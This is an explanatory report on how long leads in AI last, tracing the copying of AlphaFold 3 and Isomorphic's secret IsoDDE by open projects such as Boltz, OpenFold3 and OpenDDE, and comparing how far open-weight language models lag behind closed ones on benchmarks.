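In 2021, the year DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, Demis Hassabis founded Isomorphic Labs within Google's parent company, Alphabet, to design drugs with AI. Alphabet could now hope to make money from structure prediction, and its next two programs were less open than AlphaFold 2. DeepMind and Isomorphic published AlphaFold 3 in May 2024 with pseudocode but without code or weights. In February 2026 Isomorphic announced a much more accurate system, IsoDDE, and kept the method secret.

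Several groups had copied AlphaFold 3 by the end of 2024, although most of the copies were poor at predicting how antibodies bind. IsoDDE has been harder to copy. Within five months, a program called OpenDDE came close to it on antibodies, but its developers did not try to match IsoDDE on drug molecules, the subject of most of Isomorphic's deals.

### What AlphaFold 3 added

Many drugs are small molecules that attach to a protein and change what the protein does. A chemist designing one wants to know where on the protein it will attach, which way round it will sit, and how the protein will shift to make room. AlphaFold 2 could not predict this because it handled only proteins. AlphaFold 3 predicts the joint structure of a protein and whatever binds to it, which may be another protein, DNA, RNA, a metal ion or a small molecule. Researchers call this co-folding.

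The mixture of molecules complicates the design. Proteins are built from 20 standard amino acids, so a network can treat each amino acid as one unit. Drug molecules have no standard parts, so AlphaFold 3 treats each of their atoms as a unit. One part of the network computes how the units relate to each other. Another part then starts with the atoms in random positions and moves them, step by step, into a plausible structure. Different random starts can lead to different structures, so the program produces several candidates and has to pick the best.

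### The protest and the journal's defence

Scientists could use AlphaFold 3 only through a website, which allowed ten predictions a day, barred commercial use and accepted only a fixed list of small molecules. Nobody outside Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs could therefore test the program on a new drug, although one of the paper's main claims was that it could predict how drugs bind.

Within days, ten researchers wrote to *Nature*, which had published the paper, to object that the journal had not enforced its own rules on sharing code (Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues, 2024, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*). One of the ten, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. The researchers accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, but not that they should get a scientific journal's approval for results that nobody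 can reproduce. They also predicted that turning the pseudocode into a working program would take "months of effort".

*Nature*'s editor in chief, Magdalena Skipper, replied that the journal makes exceptions to its code policy, for example for biosecurity risks, and then asks for an alternative such as pseudocode (quoted in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability*). In an editorial, *Nature* added that private companies now fund most research and publish little of it in journals, so journals should work with them. Mohammed AlQuraishi, who co-founded OpenFold, called this a double standard, because academics have to supply their code.

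Pushmeet Kohli, DeepMind's head of AI science, gave a commercial reason for the decision, telling *Nature* that the company had to balance access for scientists against Alphabet's wish to pursue drug discovery through Isomorphic. Biosecurity doesn't explain the decision well. The magazine GEN reports John Jumper, one of the paper's senior authors, as saying that DeepMind and Isomorphic had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the benefits far outweighed the added risk.

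After more than 500 people signed the letter, DeepMind and Isomorphic promised to release the model for academic use within six months. By the end of May 2024 the letter had over 1,000 signatures. The protest probably changed DeepMind's plans, since the company had published without code and made its promise only after scientists objected.

DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's code and weights in November 2024, but on terms that protected Isomorphic. DeepMind decides who gets the weights, and users may not use them commercially, train them further, or distil them into another model. OpenFold's developers had trained on AlphaFold 2's predictions, but nobody copying AlphaFold 3 could legally do the same with its predictions.

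### The copies, in order

Rivals had released their own versions before November. HelixFold3, from the Chinese technology company Baidu, came out in August 2024 for non-commercial use. In September the American start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1. The company reported that Chai-1 placed the small molecule correctly in 77% of cases on PoseBusters, a collection of proteins with drug-like molecules attached, compared with 76% for AlphaFold 3. By this measure, Chai-1 matched AlphaFold 3 four months after AlphaFold 3 came out.

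ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, also released a copy, Protenix, within months. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) followed with Boltz-1 in November 2024. MIT Jameel Clinic's *Introducing Boltz-1* describes it as the first model with AlphaFold 3's accuracy that was fully open-source and that companies could use. The release included the weights, training code and data. According to Ouyang's *Democratizing science with Boltz-1*, a small team, mostly PhD students, built the model in four months. University groups in this field usually have only a handful of GPUs, so the team borrowed more from the US Department of Energy and a drug company, Genesis Therapeutics. Preparing the Protein Data Bank's records for training also took a lot of trial and error.

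Six months after the AlphaFold 3 paper, these reimplementations gave companies roughly what DeepMind had withheld from them. The copies varied in quality much more than the PoseBusters result suggests. Antibodies, the proteins the immune system uses to recognise intruders, are a harder test because the part that grips the target varies so much from one to the next. In *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine*, Hua, Ma and colleagues (2026), who built OpenDDE, tested several copies on antibodies using 2026ARK-AB, a set of 164 recently published structures they had assembled. The last column of the table gives the share of antibody-target contacts that each program predicted acceptably.

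| Program | Developer | First release | Licence | Acceptable on 2026ARK-AB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelixFold3 | Baidu | August 2024 | Non-commercial | Not tested |
| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery | September 2024 | Non-commercial at first, later Apache | 16.7% |
| Protenix | ByteDance | Late 2024 | Apache | 50.0% (version 1) |
| Boltz-1 | MIT | November 2024 | MIT | 25.0% |
| Boltz-2 | MIT | June 2025 | MIT | Not tested |
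| OpenFold3 | OpenFold Consortium | October 2025 (preview) | Apache | 21.9% |

The Apache and MIT licences let anyone use, change and sell the models they cover. Unlike Stockfish's licence, they do not require a seller to publish its changes, so a drug company can build on these models in private.

Protenix's score is for a later version than the one ByteDance first released, so it doesn't show how good the copies were in 2024. Isomorphic's own tests of IsoDDE allow a rough comparison between AlphaFold 3 and a copy. On 334 antibody structures, IsoDDE made 2.3 times as many high-quality predictions as AlphaFold 3 and 19.8 times as many as Boltz-2, which came out a year after AlphaFold 3. AlphaFold 3 therefore made between eight and nine times as many as Boltz-2. So by late 2024 the copies had roughly matched AlphaFold 3 at placing small molecules but were still far behind it on antibodies.

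Unlike AlphaFold 3, Boltz-2 also predicts binding affinity, or how tightly a molecule holds on to a protein. Chemists often estimate this with free energy perturbation (FEP), which simulates the physics of gradually changing one candidate molecule into another. *Boltz-2* (Passaro, Corso, Wohlwend and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy approaching that of FEP at more than 1,000 times the speed. Academics had seldom shared their own affinity programs. Claus Wilke, a biologist at the University of Texas, blames the belief that such code could make money, and thinks it held the field back for decades.

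OpenFold3 took the longest. The OpenFold Consortium, led by AlQuraishi, released only a preview in October 2025, 17 months after the AlphaFold 3 paper. In *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*, AlQuraishi told Understanding AI that AlphaFold 3 was much more "finicky" to train than AlphaFold 2. The consortium had largely managed to copy AlphaFold 2 in its first training run. But AlphaFold 3 has to learn several kinds of molecule at once, and improving its predictions for one kind can make its predictions for another worse.

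OpenFold3 also needed about 100 times as much generated data. DeepMind had trained AlphaFold 3 partly on tens of millions of AlphaFold 2's predictions, and the consortium had to produce its own. By December 2025 the project had used about $17 million of donated computing, and AlQuraishi estimated the cost of the data alone at around $15 million. The published material also lacked some of DeepMind's settings. In the Science News article *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*, Woody Sherman, who chairs the consortium's executive committee, said that these settings matter in a large model and that "nobody's specifying" them.

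On antibodies, the preview did slightly worse than Boltz-1, which students had built in four months. But the consortium published the data it had generated, and OpenDDE's developers later trained on some of it, so one copy made the next easier to build, as had happened in Go.

### Why drug companies paid for a free copy

Pharmaceutical companies have helped fund OpenFold since 2022, even though their competitors can use it too. This can still be a good investment, because the alternative may be to depend on Isomorphic, which designs drugs of its own. A firm with the only accurate co-folding program could charge a high price for it or keep the best targets for itself, but it could do neither if a comparable program was free.

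Drug companies lose little by sharing a prediction program, because they compete through their choice of diseases, private data, laboratories and clinical trials. The cost is also small. If the consortium's members had paid the whole $17 million themselves, each of the 37 shares would have been about $460,000. Understanding AI judges this cheaper than licensing a model from a supplier such as Isomorphic. Members also get early access to new models and a vote on what the project does next, which gives them a reason to pay rather than wait for the free release.

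Their support for openness has limits. In October 2025 five drug companies joined a project to train OpenFold3 on their private structures and keep the result to themselves. Only about 2% of the public structures used to train AlphaFold 3 and OpenFold3 include a drug-like molecule, according to Robin Röhm, whose company Apheris runs the project. Drug companies have thousands more structures that do.

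None of the five companies has to show its structures to the others. Each trains its own copy of OpenFold3 on 4,000 to 8,000 protein-drug pairs and sends the trained model to Apheris, which combines the five models into one. Apheris then returns the combined model to each company for another round of training, and the cycle repeats. The final version should reflect about 20,000 pairs without containing any of them. So the companies share the part of the system that Isomorphic could otherwise sell them and keep the improved version within the group.

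### What Isomorphic reported about IsoDDE

IsoDDE stands for Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine. On 10 February 2026 Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported four kinds of result.

The first concerned small molecules. Programs like AlphaFold 3 do best on proteins and drugs that resemble their training examples, but a chemist working on a new kind of drug needs good predictions for unfamiliar ones. The Runs N' Poses benchmark sorts its test cases by similarity to the training data. In the least similar group, IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3. AlQuraishi found this the most impressive result because it suggested that Isomorphic had "done something pretty novel".

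IsoDDE far outperformed AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2 on antibodies, as already described. It was notably accurate on the antibody's most variable loop, which is hard to predict and often important for binding.

IsoDDE predicted binding affinity better than every other deep-learning method on three public benchmarks, and it could also beat FEP, whose accuracy Boltz-2 had only approached. Unlike FEP, IsoDDE doesn't need to start from an experimentally measured structure, so chemists could use it on proteins that nobody has crystallised.

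Finally, IsoDDE can find pockets, the hollows in a protein where a drug might attach, from the amino acid sequence alone. Isomorphic tested it on cereblon, a protein that helps cells mark damaged proteins for destruction. For 15 years researchers had known of one main drug pocket on it. A 2026 experiment found a second, which is hidden until a molecule opens it, and IsoDDE located both.

Isomorphic published a 27-page technical report on IsoDDE with very little detail about the method. In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, AlQuraishi called the system "a major advance, on the scale of an AlphaFold4", but added that "we know nothing of the details". Isomorphic's president, Max Jaderberg, said its models were "profoundly different" from other groups' and that the company would not reveal how they work.

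Followers therefore had less to go on than Baker's group, which had DeepMind's outline of AlphaFold 2. Followers knew what was possible and which benchmarks to aim for, but they couldn't use the program itself. *Introducing IsoDDE, ready or not*, a blog post on the announcement, points out that outsiders cannot send IsoDDE a protein and get back a prediction. This means a rival can't distil IsoDDE, and can compare its own program's results only with the scores Isomorphic chose to publish. The post predicts that other companies will withhold their models too.

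### Did private data make the difference?

If IsoDDE's accuracy came from a better design, others might find that design or one as good, but if it came from data that only drug companies have, they would need that data too. Diego del Alamo, a computational biologist at the drug company Takeda, raised the second possibility. Isomorphic had worked hard to form partnerships with drug companies, which might have given it access to their private structures. He wrote that "we don't know how impactful that extra data is".

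Gabriele Corso, one of Boltz-2's developers, doubted that private data was essential to the results. His team was still making gains with public data, and he called IsoDDE "a new baseline to match — but also to pass". Corso had a stake in this because he leads Boltz, the company that took over the MIT models and competes with Isomorphic.

Isomorphic's statements show that it finds extra data worth having, but not how much of IsoDDE's reported accuracy came from it. Its director of machine learning, Michael Schaarschmidt, said the company uses public data, artificial data and sources that it tries to license. Jaderberg added that other versions of IsoDDE, including some made for partners, use different data from the version in the report.

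OpenDDE has since given some support to Corso's view. Its developers trained it on public structures and on predictions made from public sequences, and it came close to IsoDDE on antibodies, so most of IsoDDE's lead on antibodies can't have required private data. But private data would help most with small molecules, because the public archive has thousands of antibody structures and few structures with drug-like molecules. OpenDDE was not built to compete on small molecules, so Del Alamo may still be right about them.

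More public data of that kind is slowly arriving. In August 2026 the OpenBind project released an open co-folding model, OpenBind-0, and 717 new structures of proteins with small molecules attached (Colbert, 2026, *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery*). Developers can use the structures to test how well their programs predict a drug's position on a protein, but 717 is far fewer than the roughly 20,000 pairs that the five companies are pooling.

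### OpenDDE

Aureka (2026), an AI drug discovery company in California and Shanghai, released OpenDDE. According to OpenDDE's model card (OpenDDE, 2026), the first version appeared on 3 July 2026, less than five months after IsoDDE. Aureka published the weights, code and benchmarks under the Apache licence.

Hua and colleagues could not follow IsoDDE's method, so they built OpenDDE by extending AlphaFold 3's openly described design. OpenDDE is therefore an independent reconstruction of IsoDDE's results. The researchers mainly made the network larger, tripling the width of the part that works out how the molecules' units relate to each other. That part then needed about nine times as much computation to run. The whole network has 655 million parameters.

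AlphaFold 3 treats an amino acid as one unit until it places the atoms. OpenDDE first splits the amino acid into its backbone, which forms the protein chain, and its side chain, which sticks out and often touches the other molecule. The network can then work out how each side chain should fit against its neighbours before it places any atoms. OpenDDE's training also added a reward for surfaces that fit together and penalties for gaps and overlapping atoms.

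Training took six weeks on 400 GPUs and another week on 64 newer ones, after five weeks of preparing data on 80. Hua and colleagues estimate that the training used about 414,000 GPU-hours, which they convert to 54 years on a single GPU, though the correct figure is about 47. OpenFold had needed 5.7 GPU-years. Even allowing for differences between chips, keeping up with the best structure prediction now takes several times as much computing as it did then, while in Go the cost of matching a fixed standard fell. A university laboratory would struggle to pay for such a run, though a start-up evidently could.

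OpenDDE scored highest on all three sets of antibody structures that Hua and colleagues used. They rated each prediction with DockQ, which measures from 0 to 1 how closely the predicted contact between two molecules matches the real one. A prediction above 0.23 counts as acceptable, and one above 0.8 as high quality. The first column of results gives the share of acceptable predictions when OpenDDE picks its own best candidate. The second gives the share when somebody who knows the true structure makes the pick.

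| Test set | OpenDDE's own choice | Best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| PXMeter-AB | 51.0% | 65.9% |
| FoldBench-AB | 70.0% | 81.9% |
| 2026ARK-AB | 66.4% | 80.1% |

The next best program on 2026ARK-AB was ESMFold2, an open model that Biohub (2026), a research organisation in California, had released in May. It scored 51.0%, so the best open score rose by 15 percentage points in about five weeks.

The difference between the two columns shows that OpenDDE often produces a good structure but selects a worse one. Generating more candidates widens the difference. With hundreds of random starts on FoldBench-AB, the best candidate was good more than 90% of the time, up from about 66% with one. But the structure OpenDDE selected was high quality only about 34% of the time, up from about 28%. A follower could therefore improve a lot by getting better at selecting among its candidates, even if the candidates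 themselves were no better.

The paper's abstract claims "IsoDDE-level co-folding accuracy", which is slightly too strong. Aureka's announcement is more careful and says that OpenDDE "narrows the gap". A chart in the paper plots antibody accuracy against the amount of training for several programs. OpenDDE is the most accurate of them, ahead of AlphaFold 3 and the first version of Protenix, which had less training, but it falls short of the level marked for IsoDDE. The curve also flattens as training increases, so closing the rest of the gap by size alone would be expensive, though Hua and colleagues plan to try with a model of more than a billion parameters.

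OpenDDE is much further behind on the rest of what IsoDDE does. It doesn't predict binding affinity, and Hua and colleagues don't claim that it is good at placing small molecules or at searching large collections of them for possible drugs. They found little connection between how well a model predicts contacts between proteins and how well it places small molecules, so OpenDDE's antibody results don't show that it places them well. Users can ask it to design new proteins, since its training included some design, but the developers list design as a future extension that they have yet to validate. They also warn in the model card that OpenDDE is a preview, not yet ready for routine use in a company's research.

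OpenDDE therefore lags IsoDDE by about five months, if coming close on antibodies counts as catching up. It has not been shown to match IsoDDE on small molecules and affinity, where IsoDDE's results would be most useful to a drug company.

### Selling designs, selling predictions

Isomorphic makes money from IsoDDE without letting anyone else use it. "We're not selling access to the models," Jaderberg said in November 2026. Under a deal Isomorphic announced in January 2026, it designs molecules by computer, and the drug company Johnson & Johnson tests them and develops the successful ones. Eli Lilly and Novartis have together pledged almost $3 billion to similar projects, according to pharmaphorum's *J&J bets on Isomorphic for AI-powered drug hunt*. Merck signed a deal in November 2026 for small molecules against a cancer target. Merck will supply data for IsoDDE to work on, according to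 Morningstar's *Merck, Isomorphic Labs Enter Strategic Research Collaboration* (2026).

A partner that receives a molecule learns little about how IsoDDE chose it. This protects Isomorphic against copying far better than DeepMind's website did, and a partner such as Merck may also supply data that rivals lack. But much of the money depends on later results. Nexithon Technologies' *Boltz raises $110M Series A as molecular token usage jumps 50x* (2026) cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that, in AI deals among the 20 largest drug companies in 2025, only about 2% of the total announced value was due at the start, and 60% to 90% depended on success in clinical trials or sales.

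Investors are betting that Isomorphic Labs can stay ahead. It raised $5 billion in November 2026, bringing the total from its three announced rounds to $7.7 billion, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). When it announced the round, the company said its drug candidates were showing good results in tests before human trials and that IsoDDE remained proprietary.

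Boltz, the best-known copier, has also started to keep some of its models proprietary. Understanding AI had reported that Boltz promised to keep its models open and earn money from services, but warned that Boltz's incentives favored closing them. In June 2026 Boltz released its first proprietary models, one for small molecules and one for proteins, and began charging for their use. In experiments on ten difficult targets, the small-molecule model found molecules that bind to six, with at most 51 compounds tested per target. Because these are laboratory results rather than benchmark scores, they can't show how close Boltz has come to IsoDDE.

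By November, Boltz had raised $110 million, and six of the 20 largest drug companies were paying customers. Its free models had attracted about 100,000 scientists, and some of their employers now pay for its newer models. Boltz can charge for these only while they are clearly better than the free ones, which anyone can still download and improve.

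## How long leads lasted, and what makes copying fast or slow

How long a lead lasted depends heavily on what counts as its end. In Go, chess and protein structure prediction, the first serious copies appeared three to seven months after the leader showed its system. Rivals took closer to two years to match the leader, and nobody has yet matched everything IsoDDE does.

### The lags under three standards

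The table gives each lag in months. A first serious copy is a trained program that does the task well, even if it is clearly weaker than the leader's. Near parity means the remaining gap is small, at least for part of the task. Parity or better means the evidence, which is often indirect, indicates that the follower has matched or passed the leader.

| Leader's system | Clock starts | First serious copy | Near parity | Parity or better |
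|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 6 (Facebook's prototype) | 16 (ELF OpenGo) | 20 (KataGo) |
| AlphaZero, in chess | December 2017 | 4 (Leela Chess Zero) | 13 (Leela Chess Zero) | 28 (Leela Chess Zero) |
| AlphaFold 2 | November 2020 | 6.5 (RoseTTAFold) | 6.5 (RoseTTAFold, for some uses) | About 24 (OpenFold) |
| AlphaFold 3 | May 2024 | 3 (HelixFold3) | 4 (Chai-1, on small molecules) | At most 26 (OpenDDE, on antibodies) |
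| IsoDDE | February 2026 | 5 (OpenDDE, on antibodies) | 5 (OpenDDE, on antibodies) | None by December 2026 |

The median lead is 5 months in the first column and 6.5 in the second. In the third it is between 20 and 26 months, depending on when a follower first passed AlphaFold 3 on antibodies and how long IsoDDE keeps its lead. The typical lead is therefore four or five times as long under the strictest standard as under the loosest.

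Some of these entries depend on who counts as a follower. The chess row tracks Leela because it copied AlphaZero's method. But Stockfish 10, which had no neural network, may have caught up with AlphaZero by December 2018, after only 12 months, and a player who wanted the best analysis had no reason to care which method produced it. AlphaFold 2's lead lasted seven and a half months for biologists who only wanted predictions, but about two years for a laboratory that wanted to retrain the program.

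The measured lag also depends on the starting date. Leela's lag falls from 28 months to 16 if it is counted from the full AlphaZero paper of December 2018.

### Late announcements and missing cases

The clock in the table starts when the leader made its system public, but groups usually have a system for a while before they announce it. The leader's real head start is

real lead = announced lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

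The table probably understates most of the leads by several months, because the leading systems were working well before their results became public. DeepMind submitted the AlphaGo Zero paper to *Nature* in April 2017, six months before it appeared, so its lead over Facebook's prototype was about a year, not six months. AlphaFold 2 made its contest predictions in the middle of 2020, some months before the organisers announced the result. Followers have delays too, but they tend to be shorter, because volunteers work in public and a group that is behind gains little from secrecy.

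A leader can also keep improving a system after publishing it, as DeepMind apparently did with AlphaZero. Rivals may therefore have matched the published version when DeepMind already had a stronger one.

The second bias comes from the choice of cases. The table includes only systems that their owners announced and other people wanted to copy. Sony's Gran Turismo Sophy, a racing program announced in February 2022, isn't there because no outside group appears to have matched it. Leaving out such cases makes copying look faster than it is. Counting an uncopied system as a lead that is still running corrects for this. Sophy's lead had lasted 58 months by December 2026, and adding it as a sixth case moves the middle value for full parity only slightly, to between 22 and 27 months. An average would be more sensitive, since a single ten-year lead would dominate it.

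This remedy doesn't work for systems that nobody announced. A trading firm or an intelligence agency might have had a superhuman narrow system for years without telling anyone, and we can't know how many such leads are missing. A long lead also doesn't prove that a system was hard to copy. Three years passed between DeepNash and the much cheaper Ataraxos, but few groups were working on Stratego.

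### General AI models

Leads are easier to measure among general models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, because companies release new ones often and many models are scored on the same tests. The usual comparison is between open-weight models and closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private.

In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had lagged behind the best closed models by an average of three months since January 2023. It put the average at four months for January to May 2026. Both estimates use an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. To calculate the lag on a given day, the 2026 analysis took the best open-weight model then available and measured the time since the best closed model was last not significantly better.

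Other sources measure the lag differently. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses another index and dates individual models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. The British government's AI Security Institute tested models on hacking in July 2026 for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers the same skills for Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a test that uses 60 photographs to see how well models reason about assembling IKEA furniture.

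| Comparison | When | Open-weight lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI, general index | January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 on a stricter standard |
| Raschka, best open-weight model | November and December 2026 | 2 at release, 3 a month later |
| Mozilla, task length | September 2026 | 4.4 |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | July 2026 | 4 to 5 |
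| AISI, long simulated attacks | July 2026 | Almost 7, for the best open-weight model |
| Barry, hacking index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, furniture assembly | September 2026 | 7 |
| Nine public benchmarks | 2026 | 4 to 6 |
| Eight private benchmarks | 2026 | 8 to 10 |

### Why the estimates differ

Part of the spread comes from how a match is defined. To allow for noise in the scores, Epoch AI recalculated its index many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations, so a model that is probably still weaker could pass. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six.

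Measuring the gap in capability gives a similar result. The best open-weight model was 8 index points behind on average. Epoch AI also found that the best models have gained 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024. At that rate, 8 points is about seven months of progress, so four months is a somewhat low estimate of the lag. The 7-point gap that Epoch reported in 2025 isn't strictly comparable, because the index shifts as new results come in. For example, GPT-5 led OpenAI's earlier model o3 by at least four points in the 2025 figures but by less than three in the 2026 figures.

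The measured lag also depends on whether a study counts only the day a model comes out or every day until the next one. When the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched the score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days, according to Raschka. If a new open-weight leader always arrived 64 days late and kept its lead for three months, the lag would climb from 64 days to about 155 before each new release. The average would be about 110 days, or three and a half months, although headlines on each release day would report about two months.

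Mozilla's estimate depends on a conversion from task length to time. In its analysis, closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight ones could, and the length that closed models could handle doubled every 5.5 months. The lag is therefore

5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

Mozilla also gives a doubling time of 3.9 months for open-weight models. If both trends continued, open-weight models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months. None of the other measurements suggests so large a change, and the doubling times are probably too uncertain to project 11 months ahead.

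A model can also lag further behind in one skill than in another. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was probably the best open-weight model at the time. CAISI, the American government's counterpart to the British institute, found it about level overall with a closed model from December 2025, a lag of six months, but level on hacking with one from February 2026, a lag of four. In Epoch's numbers the lag is longer in hacking, so which lag is longer seems to depend on the tests and on which models were out at the time.

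A rival can also be only a few months behind and still be much less capable. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Two closed models released in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in hacking skill that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 was only four months behind on short tasks, but the leaders had improved a lot in those months. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would soon repeat those jumps. Barry's later estimate of a longer lag may mean that they were slow to do so, although the two studies used different tests.

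Long tasks seem to produce longer lags, though AISI had fewer long tests than short ones. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models four months older. In AISI's simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps, or roughly 20 hours for a human expert, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. It kept up with a newer closed model until step 11 and then stalled, which looks more like a single obstacle than an accumulation of small errors. AISI could not tell whether it lacked hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan. Small differences in reliability also matter more when a task has many steps. A model that succeeds at each step 99% of the time would complete all 32 steps in 72% of attempts, while one that succeeds 95% of the time would do so in 19%.

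The longest lags, 8 to 10 months, come from benchmarks whose questions are private. Epoch AI suggests that developers of open-weight models tune them harder for public benchmarks, which makes them look closer to the leaders than they are. If so, the lag on private benchmarks is a better guide to how the models do on unfamiliar work. But it may be a little too high, because some testers keep their questions secret by running Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes perform worse than the original. A few leading companies have also had some access to supposedly private tests, which may have helped their scores.

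Benchmarks also become outdated. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that models from different years should not be judged on one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark is a product of its era. Once the leaders score close to full marks on a test, followers can close the gap on it while falling further behind on harder work.

Every figure in the table measures the time until anyone could download the capability. The first rival usually catches up sooner. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 February 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (5 March) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 (16 April) came out within eight weeks and scored within about half a point of one another on Epoch's index, which is well inside the margin of error. Leading laboratories don't always release their best work, so these companies may also have had better models, and the index provides little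 information about those.

These lags are shorter than the roughly two years that followers needed to fully match the narrow systems. Money probably explains much of the difference. Several of the world's richest companies are competing to build general models, while volunteers and university laboratories did much of the copying in chess and protein prediction. The targets also differ, because an open-weight model counts as having caught up when it reaches a level the leader has already passed.

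### What makes copying fast

A leader helps its rivals by showing that a result is possible. Before the announcement, a rival has to decide whether to spend money on something that may be impossible. OpenDDE is the clearest case, because it came close to Isomorphic's test scores on antibodies in five months, even though Isomorphic had published little beyond those scores. Some of that progress would have happened anyway, because other open models were improving too. But a company can learn from a published score how much better its own program could be, which makes a large training run easier to justify.

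A published method saves rivals from having to find one themselves, and this helped every group that copied AlphaGo Zero. Economics research finds a similar effect over longer periods. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* uses citations to trace how ideas spread, and finds that one firm's science typically took 3.3 years to reach another firm, compared with 4.8 years for technology. Much of the science was in journals that anyone could read. But rivals still have to notice a publication, and chess programmers were slow to notice NNUE.

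Followers also move faster when they can get the data without the leader's help. In Go, they could generate it through self-play, and for AlphaFold 2, they could use the public archive of protein structures. AlphaFold 3 was harder to copy because the data OpenFold's developers lacked was very expensive to generate.

As costs fall, copying becomes possible for developers who could not have afforded to make the first copy, such as KataGo's. General models have also become cheaper to use. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less before. Large models can be cheap to run too if their weights are open. In the British institute's simulated attacks, a full-length run cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Lower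 costs speed up copying most when the target stays the same, as it did in Go but not in protein prediction.

Distillation lets a follower train its system on the outputs of the leader's system. Followers of the narrow systems usually did this openly, as when OpenFold trained on AlphaFold 2's predictions and Stockfish on Leela's evaluations. Among companies that sell general models, distillation has led to conflict. In February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the US Congress that the Chinese company DeepSeek was still distilling its models. The same month Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

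Those numbers measure only how much the companies allegedly took, so they can't establish how much it improved their models. Both accusers also had an interest in the answer, since they compete with the Chinese companies and want tighter controls on them. Distillation probably shortens the lag, because the leader's answers can replace expensive human examples and trial and error. Some delay remains, because a rival can't start until it has access to the leader's model, and then it still has to collect the answers and train on them. Isomorphic prevents this kind of copying by not letting outsiders query IsoDDE.

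### What makes copying slow

Private data protects a leader only if it contains something that public data lacks. The OpenFold experiments showed that keeping ordinary protein structures secret would have given a leader little advantage. Private structures with drug-like molecules offer more protection because few of them are public. A follower without a partner in the drug industry would have to repeat the experiments, and more computing power would not speed those up by much.

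Copying is harder when one firm owns the environment where a program learns, as Sony does with Gran Turismo Sophy. Sony's AI division trained the program to drive in Gran Turismo, a realistic racing game made by another part of Sony, and in October 2021 Sophy beat a team of four of the world's best players. The game runs only on Sony's PlayStation consoles. It also runs in real time, so a program can't practice faster than that, as it could in a purpose-built simulator. Sony could connect its training software directly to a large number of consoles. An outsider who knew the whole method would still need Sony's permission to do the same.

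Since 2023 players have been able to race against a version of Sophy in Gran Turismo 7, but Sony has not released what others would need to rebuild it. Others could train a driver in a different simulator, and it might be just as good, but they couldn't show this because the two drivers could not race each other. Sophy's long lead is therefore partly a result of Sony's control over the game in which a rival would have to be tested.

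Rivals won't try to copy a result they don't know exists, but they may still reach it independently. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised the encryption method now known as RSA. GCHQ kept it secret until 1997, but three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who knew nothing of his work published the same method in 1977. GCHQ's lead therefore lasted about four years, despite complete secrecy.

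Ordinary companies can rarely keep secrets for that long. In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published data from 100 American firms on how quickly their secrets got out. On average, rivals knew about a decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. They generally learned the details of how it worked within about a year. The study predates the internet and modern AI, but the main channels it implies, such as staff who change jobs and suppliers who talk, still exist.

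Some of what a follower needs to copy a system is not written anywhere. Von Hippel (1988) observes in *The Sources of Innovation* that engineers who lack a piece of know-how often can't find it in print, so they have to work it out themselves or ask someone who knows, who may well work for a competitor. The developers of OpenFold3 had this problem because the AlphaFold 3 paper left out some settings. Those omissions can't explain why their preview took 17 months while a small team at MIT had a copy in six, since both groups worked from the same paper, though the OpenFold group had also taken on more work.

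### Imitation in ordinary industries

In an earlier study, published in 1981, Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner examined the cost and time needed to copy 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms. Rivals had already copied 34 of the products, and the innovating firms estimated the cost and time for the other 14. Mansfield reports in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that a legal copy cost about 65% as much as the original on average and took about 70% as long.

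Costs varied widely around the averages. For about half the products, the copy cost either less than 40% or more than 90% as much as the original. For one product in seven, the copy cost at least as much as the original, even though it was no better. In many of these cases, the innovator had a technical edge from years of work on related products, which a rival could not get from a patent or by taking the product apart.

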